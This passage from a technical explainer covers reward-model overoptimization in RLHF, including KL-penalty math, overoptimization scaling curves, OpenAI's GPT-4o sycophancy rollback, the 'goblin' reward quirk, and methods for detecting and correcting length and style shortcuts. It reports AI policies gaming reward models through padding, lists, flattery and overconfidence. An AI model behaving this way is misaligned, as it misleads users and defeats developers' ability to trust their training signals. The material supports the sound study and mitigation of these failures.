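$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

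The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective, so $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$ must be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives the formula.

For any two answers, $Z(x)$ cancels, so training multiplies the odds between them by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$, as in the boiling-point example. With $\beta = 1$, the earlier length bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a policy that began with even odds would write the longer answer 60% of the time, as often as annotators chose it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, as we found earlier. The table shows how often the policy would write the longer of two answers that differ only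 by this bonus.

| Starting share of the longer answer | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 4% | 37% | 97% |
| 10% | 14% | 30% | 87% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 60% | 79% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

If 60% of annotators prefer one kind of answer, the policy can therefore end up giving that kind almost every time. The result also depends on how often the policy gave such answers at the start, since multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

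The same logic applies to any feature that a response either has or lacks. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a feature more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the starting model's responses that have it than among those that lack it. When the KL penalty is strong, comparing average scores is enough. When it is weak, a few responses with the feature and extremely high scores can make the feature more common, even if it lowers the score on average.

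They tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user expressed a wrong belief. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them all. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

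In best-of-n, the reward model can only pick a response that appears among the samples, so if 1% of samples are padded, at most 15% of best-of-16 answers will be. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, but it may stop well short of the optimum. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) at Apple estimated the highest average score that any method could reach at each KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to it on both of their tasks, while tuned PPO and DPO runs fell well below. The percentages in the table therefore describe the result of long and effective training and don't predict how a particular run will turn out.

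### Why quality rises before it falls

A shortcut doesn't have to spoil training from the start. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible answers. Two ordinary answers start with a probability of 49% each and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third starts with a probability of 2% and has a true quality of only 0.4. Each answer's score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, which is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others. The scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

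| Policy | Share of the rare answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first the policy raises its score mostly by replacing the mediocre answer with the good one. After that, it can raise the score further only by writing the bad answer. Score and quality have a correlation of 0.82 across the starting model's answers, so this reward model would look sound in an ordinary test.

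### The overoptimization curves

Plotting this rise and fall for a real policy would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the ground truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels, then optimized policies against these smaller models while tracking the gold score.

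The small scorer's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, leveled off and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain $R$ in gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and $b$ sets how fast errors in the small scorer reduce the gain. Both depend on the scorer and the method. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at $d = 2$, or about 150 samples. The team chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

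Larger reward models produced higher gold scores that declined more slowly. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes through the same data did no better than one, while a single pass through four times as much data did much better.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL values are not directly comparable between the two methods.

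If the gold scorer itself favors long answers, padding shows up as an improvement in the study. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They also mention that optimized policies in other InstructGPT experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Adding a length correction to the objective did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

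Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and trained small Qwen3 scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score attainable with each small scorer grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest scorer, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. Under either rule, each doubling of the data raises the best gold score only a little.

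Under their theory, the KL budget should also grow with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies at most about 0.7 more KL. A team that doubles its data and then trains twice as far may end up with a worse policy. However, the experiments only involved selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed pool, so nobody has yet confirmed the rule on policies trained with reinforcement learning.

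Monteiro Paes and colleagues revised the theory behind the curves by proving that the optimal gain in score is $\beta$ times the sum of two KL divergences, one in each direction between the starting and optimized policies. Earlier work had treated the gain as proportional to $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, and the new formula reduces to that rule when scores follow a normal distribution. Their result for imperfect scorers fits the worked example above. An error of size $e$ in a response's score changes its weight by a factor of $\exp(e/\beta)$, so the harm can grow exponentially as the error grows or the penalty shrinks.

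### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier chats and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

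Changing the weights of two reward signals can make training encourage flattery instead of discouraging it, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 0.2 points for flattery and the thumbs signal adds 0.3. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.10 points. If the weights are equal, flattery raises it by 0.05 points.

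Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may be especially prone to this problem because the person who judges the answer is also the person who asked. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that such feedback produces more sycophantic reward models than labels from independent annotators do, because users who share a misconception will reward an answer that repeats it.

OpenAI's checks missed the change for different reasons. Its offline tests of behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials use measures such as thumbs-up rates, so this one shared a weakness with the new reward and was unlikely to expose that weakness. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

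OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics look good. It had also promised, in a shorter first account titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

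OpenAI did not disclose whether it trained a separate reward model on the thumbs data, what form the primary signal took, or how it weighted the two signals. The diagnosis is the company's own early assessment and does not come from a published experiment that removed one change at a time.

### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The creatures appeared mostly in metaphors and became more common with GPT-5.4.

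The main clue was an optional "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. Those instructions could explain some whimsy, but not why goblin mentions kept increasing from one model to the next.

Investigators then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality favored outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, which nobody had intended.

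Training applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet creature words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. One reason is that a policy uses the same parameters in both settings. Another is that developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples. The reward makes a verbal habit more frequent, some outputs containing it enter the supervised data, and the next model starts from a higher rate. By the formula above, any remaining bonus then multiplies a higher starting probability. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised data for GPT-5.5, along with a surplus of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

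Removing a faulty reward doesn't undo what earlier models learned from it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI instructed the model to avoid them in Codex, its coding tool.

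OpenAI calls the source a "reward signal" and has not said whether it was a trained reward model, a language model following written criteria, or something else. The case therefore shows that a learned or written standard of style can contain an accidental preference, but it isn't evidence about scalar heads in particular.

### Warning signs during training

Developers want the reward to rise during training, so a rising reward can't warn them that the policy is getting worse. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO and had another language model compare its answers with the starting model's. The reward kept rising while the policy's win rate fell almost to zero. With a 9-billion-parameter policy and different data, the decline began after about 1,500 steps, and the policy had collapsed by roughly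 step 2,600.

The most useful check is a regular comparison of the policy's responses by a judge that was not trained on the same preference data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured reward hacking with two automatic judges. A large reward model trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones detected less of it than a separate language model did, probably because it shared some of the smaller models' errors.

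Surface features of the policy's answers also need monitoring. *ODIN* (2024) uses response length to gauge reward hacking, and a program can count lists, apologies and hedges just as easily. Eisenstein and colleagues found lists in about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in Anthropic's helpfulness data, but in roughly 50% of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning. Because lists were about equally common in both groups of responses, checking the data beforehand would not have predicted this increase.

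Disagreement between reward models is another sign. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out pairs. But as reinforcement learning changed the policy's answers, the models ranked them increasingly differently, particularly under a weak KL penalty, because the training data no longer determined how to score those answers.

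The policy's hidden states may also help detect overoptimization. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a reward model had accidentally learned to favor apologies, and the researchers could use the policy's hidden states to tell overoptimized responses from normal ones. Their illustration used only eight of each, so it suggests a detection method but doesn't show that the method is reliable.

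All these checks work best for habits that somebody suspects. A broader check, suggested by the goblin investigation, compares high- and low-scoring responses to the same prompt and lists the words and phrases more common in the high-scoring group. Somebody still has to read the list and decide which differences are improvements.

### Stopping early and limiting the score

The simplest response is to save the policy regularly and keep the version from before its quality fell. A KL penalty may have much the same effect. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a stronger penalty worked like stopping sooner. They warn that this result may depend on other training settings.

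Developers can also change the score before training uses it. Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response with one from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

If the reference response scores 1, a response that scores 2 gets a reward of 0.73, one that scores 4 gets 0.95 and one that scores 6 gets 0.99. The reward therefore rises a lot when the policy becomes somewhat better than the starting model, but very little when already high scores become extreme. The table shows results after one pass through the training prompts, with win rates corrected for length.

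| Reward used in PPO | Win rate against the starting model | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Score from one model with the averaged weights of five | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

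This form of reward clipping failed completely. A likely reason is that the limits followed the running average, so the ceiling rose with the policy's scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking. *ODIN* reports that PPO's own clipping, which limits how much one update can gain by changing a response's probability, also helps.

PAR makes training more stable without correcting the scorer. A padded answer with a higher raw score still gets a higher reward. The KL penalty in these runs was only 0.005, so at the optimum, even the gap between rewards of 0.95 and 0.99 would multiply the odds of the higher-reward answer relative to the other by about 3,000. PAR held up because training ended long before that point. Fu and colleagues report that it did little to improve the best version of the policy and mainly kept quality high for longer. The reward also leveled off during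 that period, which developers can use as a signal to stop training.

### Groups of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make each mistake harder to exploit. A developer can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract points when the scores disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests these methods with a gold scorer. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented overoptimization in best-of-n, while averaging failed when 25% of the labels were wrong. With PPO, preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

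Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human comparisons. They tested two kinds of groups, each with five reward models. In the first, the models shared a pretrained backbone and differed only in the random seed for reward training. In the second, each model's backbone was pretrained from a different seed, which takes far more compute. Summaries chosen by best-of-n beat the starting model's summaries in 85.3% of comparisons with a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-backbone group, and 90% with a separate-backbone group.

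Neither kind of group prevented shortcuts that all its members had learned. The rise in lists to about 50% occurred with a group of five separately pretrained scorers. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the team trained for factual accuracy, every scorer favored short summaries with few numbers, which contain less that could be wrong.

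Averaging reward models doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose that five reward models each add 0.41 points for length and make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging their scores cuts the standard deviation of the errors to about 0.22 but leaves the length bonus at 0.41. More generally, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as a group grows, the policy approaches the one that the members' average score would produce, including any bias they share. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove the bonus either, since every score includes it. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that a high score is deserved, especially when the members learned from the same comparisons.

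*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) builds an ensemble that needs less compute by putting three scalar heads on one backbone, and reports a gold score similar to that of three full models. But the heads share nearly all their parameters, and results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that scorers with more in common correct fewer of one another's errors. Adding more scorers trained on the same preference data is the wrong remedy for a shortcut that comes from that data.

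## Removing a shortcut and checking that it is gone

Developers can correct a shortcut by changing the preference data, the reward model's design, its scores after training, or the reward used for reinforcement learning. Most of these corrections weaken the shortcut they target. There is less evidence that they improve the trained policy, and sometimes the policy learns a different shortcut instead.

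### Changing the preference data

The simplest correction for length is to discard pairs until the longer answer wins half of those that remain. But this can make a good reward model worse. In an earlier example, the longer answer won 75% of pairs when its extra words were informative and 45% when they were padding. With 500 pairs of each kind, it wins 600 out of 1,000. To balance the data, a developer drops 200 of those 600 at random. The longer answer then wins 67% of the remaining informative pairs and 35% of the remaining padded ones.

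After balancing, a reward model that can't distinguish information from padding learns no bonus for length, as intended. One that can distinguish them learns a bonus of 0.69 for informative length and a penalty of 0.61 for padding, instead of the 1.10 bonus and 0.20 penalty it would have learned from the original data. Balancing has lowered its scores for both kinds of length by 0.41, so it undervalues long answers. Lamparth and colleagues found that published results with length-balanced data fit this pattern, though the studies measured too little to rule out other explanations.

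Counterfactual pairs are extra comparisons in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. RRM, a method that Lamparth and colleagues describe, pairs a response to the prompt with a response written for another prompt and always labels the off-topic one as the loser. Off-topic responses lose whether they are long or short, so length alone is a poor guide to these labels. The method needs no annotator, but relevance is easy to judge, so these pairs probably do less to teach a reward model whether the extra words in a relevant answer are useful.

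Ties address that more directly. Here a tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in a surface feature, such as the number of emojis. As with the tie loss described earlier, training penalizes any difference between their scores. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier theory on why ordinary data can't achieve this. In ordinary data, a surface feature may predict the winner directly, or it may accompany real quality, so that the reward model credits the feature for that quality. Both problems come from the source of the comparisons, so collecting more comparisons from it doesn't remove them.

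Ties are not all equally useful. If the model's scores for the two responses differ by $m$, the strength of the correction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)$$

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1 as $m$ grows. A gap of 2 points gives a correction of 0.38, a gap of 0.2 gives 0.05, and a tie that the model already scores equally teaches it nothing. Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs first, score all the candidate ties, and keep those with the largest gaps. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that no other selection based only on the gaps does better on average, at least when the ties have a small total weight.

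They tested this with DPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In a hotel recommendation task, features such as the building's age were associated with the better hotel in training but with the worse one in the test. The model chose correctly 92.1% of the time after training with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, safe responses usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. There, the model chose correctly 68.4% of the time with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties.

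Someone still has to produce the ties, which can be difficult. Moya and colleagues could delete emojis or swap hotel details without changing which answer was better, but shortening a real answer without making it worse is much harder. They acknowledge that building reliable ties from natural preference data is an open problem.

A developer can also keep the existing pairs and change how much each one counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, did this with a method that works in four steps:

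1. Train an ordinary reward model.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of it, and record how well each version fits every training pair and every part of RM-Bench.
3. Give more weight to pairs that the altered versions fit well when they also do well on the hard RM-Bench pairs, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. Give less weight to pairs that go along with success on the easy ones.
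4. Train a new reward model with these weights. If a weight comes out negative, swap the chosen and rejected responses.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma backbone and 74,508 training pairs, accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, so overall accuracy barely changed. Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization similarly raised accuracy on the hard pairs and lowered it on the easy ones. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

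In one category, safety prompts that the assistant should answer, accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights of individual training pairs. They found 2,112 pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a full answer at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and had swapped the labels of 27% of them. Resetting their weights to 1 removed about two thirds of the damage without reducing the gain on hard pairs.

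Setting separate goals for each kind of task also protected the safety prompts, but the gain on hard pairs was smaller, at 10.2 points, and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points. Weights based on length alone performed far worse than either version. They overcorrected, so accuracy ended up higher on the hard pairs than on the easy ones.

Computing the weights took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, plus a full retraining for each set of goals. Developers can reuse the weights with other models to some extent. The weights raised hard-pair accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points with two other sizes of Gemma, but by only 2.8 points with Llama. The team used RM-Bench both to set the goals and to measure the results, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing its settings, so neither test is fully independent.

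### A separate head for length

*ODIN* builds the length correction into the reward model by putting two scalar heads on one backbone and fitting the sum of their outputs to the preference pairs. Additional loss terms push one head's output to correlate with length and keep the other's from correlating with it. After training, developers discard the length head and use the other head's score for reinforcement learning.

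Suppose two answers are equally good but one is padded. The quality head gives both 1.0, while the length head gives 0.6 to the padded answer and 0.2 to the other. The sum favors the padded answer by 0.4 points, which helps the model fit annotators' preference for longer answers. The policy's reward leaves out the length head's score, so both answers get the same reward.

The second head adds almost nothing to the size of the model, but the developer has to retrain the reward model and must know which feature to separate. Developers can easily measure length by counting words, but they have no similar count for flattery.

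### Correcting a finished reward model

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* needs no retraining. Huang and colleagues score a large set of answers, fit a smooth curve of the average score at each length, and subtract the curve:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \hat{r}(\text{length})$$

Suppose the curve puts the average score at 0.5 for 100-word answers and 1.3 for 300-word answers. A 300-word answer that scores 1.6 is 0.3 above average for its length. A 100-word answer that scores 1.0 is 0.5 above average, so it now ranks higher.

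The method fits the curve by giving more weight to answers of similar length and little weight to answers with unusual scores. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one CPU. Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Combined with a small fixed length penalty, the method raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, and the few reward models that got worse lost about 1 point at most.

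Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose the preference pairs for DPO. This raised the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by about 9.5 points for a Llama model and 7 for a Gemma model, compared with using uncorrected scores. The same procedure works for other features that a program can count. Correcting for headings, lists and bold text raised RewardBench accuracy by about 1.9 points.

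Fein and colleagues correct the hidden state instead of the score. They average the final hidden states of long correct solutions, subtract the average for short correct ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents length. They then remove the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (p^{\top} h)\, p$$

Take the small reward model from earlier, whose head has weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.5), and suppose that $p$ is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

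| Answer | Hidden state | Score | Corrected hidden state | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) | 1.0 | (0.8, −0.6, 2.0) | 1.2 |
| Padded | (1.1, −0.2, 2.0) | 1.4 | (0.8, −0.6, 2.0) | 1.2 |

For the short answer, $p^{\top}h$ is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the correction adds half of $p$ to the hidden state. For the padded answer it is 0.5, so the correction subtracts half of $p$. Both answers then have the same hidden state and the same score. With a linear head, changing the weights once to (0.16, −0.12, 0.5) gives the same scores as correcting each hidden state, so the correction adds no computation when the reward model is in use. But it also removes any information about quality that lies along $p$.

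The correction narrowed the gap between short and long correct solutions both for the older reward model that favored long solutions and for the newer ones that penalized them. It didn't significantly lower accuracy on RewardBench 2. It was particularly useful for hedging, because afterward all five reward models tended to favor direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had ranked wrongly. As the earlier tests with classifiers suggested, the correction works much less well for agreement with the user and for writing style.

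SteerRM, which Wang and colleagues use for comparison, also edits hidden states without retraining, suppressing features associated with Markdown formatting. Its best reported gain on RM-Bench's hard pairs is 13.2 points, close to the 14.2 from reweighting, so a developer should probably try this kind of edit before using 2,000 GPU-hours.

### A penalty per token

The most direct correction subtracts a fixed amount for each token during reinforcement learning. If $n$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ the penalty per 100 tokens, the reward becomes

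$$r - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

A length penalty takes one line of code, but a suitable weight $\lambda$ is hard to find because reward models use different scales. Huang and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.001 points per character on many reward models. In the DPO experiments, it gave much of the benefit of the fitted curve. But when the reward models ranked whole language models, the same penalty made one reward model's ranking worse and had no effect on another's. It also strengthened the preference for short answers in any reward model that already favored them.

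### When a correction goes too far

A correction goes too far when it removes reward that longer answers deserve. The reward model described earlier adds 0.41 points for any longer answer because it doesn't distinguish information from padding. It undervalues informative length by 0.69 points and overvalues padding by 0.61. After a correction removes the 0.41 points, the model overvalues padding by only 0.20 but undervalues informative length by 1.10. The correction moves 0.41 points of error from padded answers to informative ones and leaves the total unchanged.

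Fein and colleagues cite *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, in which Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) observed that methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and lead to poor results later in training. An answer can be too short as well as too long. A question about the boiling point of water needs one line, while a request to explain a contract needs several paragraphs, so no single length penalty suits both, and Bu and colleagues propose an adaptive correction instead. The collapse on safety prompts in *Patterning in Practice* is a clear example of overcorrection. A full answer to a harmless request is nearly always longer than a refusal, so a general push against length became a push toward refusing.

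A developer can make the correction depend on the prompt by fitting a separate length curve for each kind of task, or by applying the penalty only to requests that have short answers. Both approaches require sorting prompts by the length of answer they need, and sorting errors make the reward less accurate.

When a correction lowers quality, Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating it at partial strength. If subtracting half the curve gives a better policy than subtracting none, the full correction was too strong. If quality falls at every strength, the feature probably carries real information, and the developer should leave it uncorrected or separate its useful part from the rest.

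### When another shortcut takes over

Even a correction of the right strength can fail if the policy learns another way to raise its score. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 Llama reward model. They did four training runs at each of three length penalties (0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens).

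| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Match between confidence and correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | No change | No change |

The third measure is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy also became more confident and got more questions wrong. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's levels, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain the change. The correction would have looked successful to a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy.

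A likely reason is that hedges use tokens. The reward model already scored direct answers above hedged ones, and the penalty further favored dropping the hedges. This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the lost accuracy. The policy may also have had too few tokens to work out its answers, which would be ordinary overcorrection. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, and it used one small policy, one reward model and a strong penalty. At the highest setting, the penalty subtracted a full point for every 12 or 13 tokens.

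Response length also correlates with agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were on average about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it did not significantly increase sycophancy in the training runs.

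They sort the possible results of a correction by its effects on the policy's real quality and on its other shortcuts:

| Real quality of the policy | Other shortcuts unchanged | Another shortcut changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No real effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The right-hand column counts changes in either direction. It would include a length correction that also reduced flattery, although most developers would welcome that reduction. Developers should therefore report the direction of each change as well as its category.

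### Corrections that passed their own tests

Lamparth and colleagues next tested two published corrections, the fitted length curve and the projection, on five reward models. On AlpacaEval answers pooled across prompts, the curve cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four recent reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, all five models gave higher scores to longer solutions to the same problem after the correction.

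The earlier example with a factual question and an essay shows how this can happen. The 300-word essay scored 0.4 points higher than the 400-word one, but essays as a group scored higher than factual answers, so a straight line fitted to all six answers rises by about 0.6 points per 100 words. Subtracting this line brings the correlation between length and score across all six answers to zero, but it also takes 0.6 points more from the 400-word essay than from the 300-word one, so the preference for the shorter essay grows from 0.4 to 1.0 points.

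A developer can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting the line. In the example, the line would then fall by about 0.5 points per 100 words and correctly show a preference for short answers. This loses no useful information, because only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter.

In best-of-n selection, the fitted curve lowered the AlpacaEval win rate in two cases and raised it in two others. It also cut GSM8K accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model. The projection did better, improving results with four of the five reward models.

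Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published corrections, including these two. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them. Another 12 improved the trained policy or the selected answers, but the papers didn't report what happened to a stated list of other shortcuts. For the remaining 13, the papers never measured the effect on a policy's quality. None of the 30 papers measured the confidence of the resulting policy, and none reported enough to certify a success, though some of the corrections may well have worked.

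### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a larger or better test set of fixed answers would not fill this gap. In their proof, they construct one correction with four different outcomes that all look the same on the test set.

Suppose each answer has a length, a confidence and a true quality, each measured as a difference from its average. The reward model's score is the sum of all three, and the correction subtracts length. On the test set the three properties are unrelated, so the corrected score is unrelated to length, as intended.

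Four developers now use this reward model, each with a different starting policy. The first policy's longer answers tend to be worse. The uncorrected reward model lowers quality by pushing this policy toward long answers, so the correction raises quality by removing that push. The fourth policy's longer answers tend to be better, so the same correction lowers quality.

If each policy reaches the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the average of any other property changes by minus its covariance with length in the starting policy's answers, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and every property scaled to a standard deviation of 1, covariance is the same as correlation:

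| Starting policy | Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, so confidence falls in the second and third cases. This version reverses the sign to match the experiment, and the argument works the same way.

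All four rows use the same test set, reward model and correction, so any result calculated from these is also the same, including accuracy, a correlation or a style-controlled score. Even labeling every test answer with its true quality wouldn't distinguish the rows, because the outcomes differ only in how length correlates with other properties in the policy's own answers.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

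- **The test answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy.** If they come from that policy and $\beta$ is known, a developer can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and estimate what training would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely writes.
- **Training reaches the optimum.** Real runs usually stop well short of it.
- **The scores are simple sums and the properties follow normal distributions.** This keeps the calculation short. The team also demonstrated all the outcomes in a simulation with a curved reward.

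The proof shows that a test result can be misleading, but not how often this happens. A good score on a fixed test may still be evidence that a correction helps, but it can't prove that the correction works for a particular policy.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the size of the score gaps. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, which can unintentionally strengthen or weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward.

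A second proof shows that measuring the trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. A developer trains one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, then compares their average quality and their average levels of the other shortcuts. This works almost by definition, because those averages define the outcome categories.

Those measurements still have three limitations. First, they depend on a trustworthy measure of quality, and developers would have little use for a reward model if they had such a measure for every task. Second, they cover only the shortcuts on the developer's list. Third, an average can stay the same while answers change, for example if the policy becomes more confident about history and less confident about medicine.

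### A checking procedure

The following procedure combines these recommendations with the tests from earlier sections.

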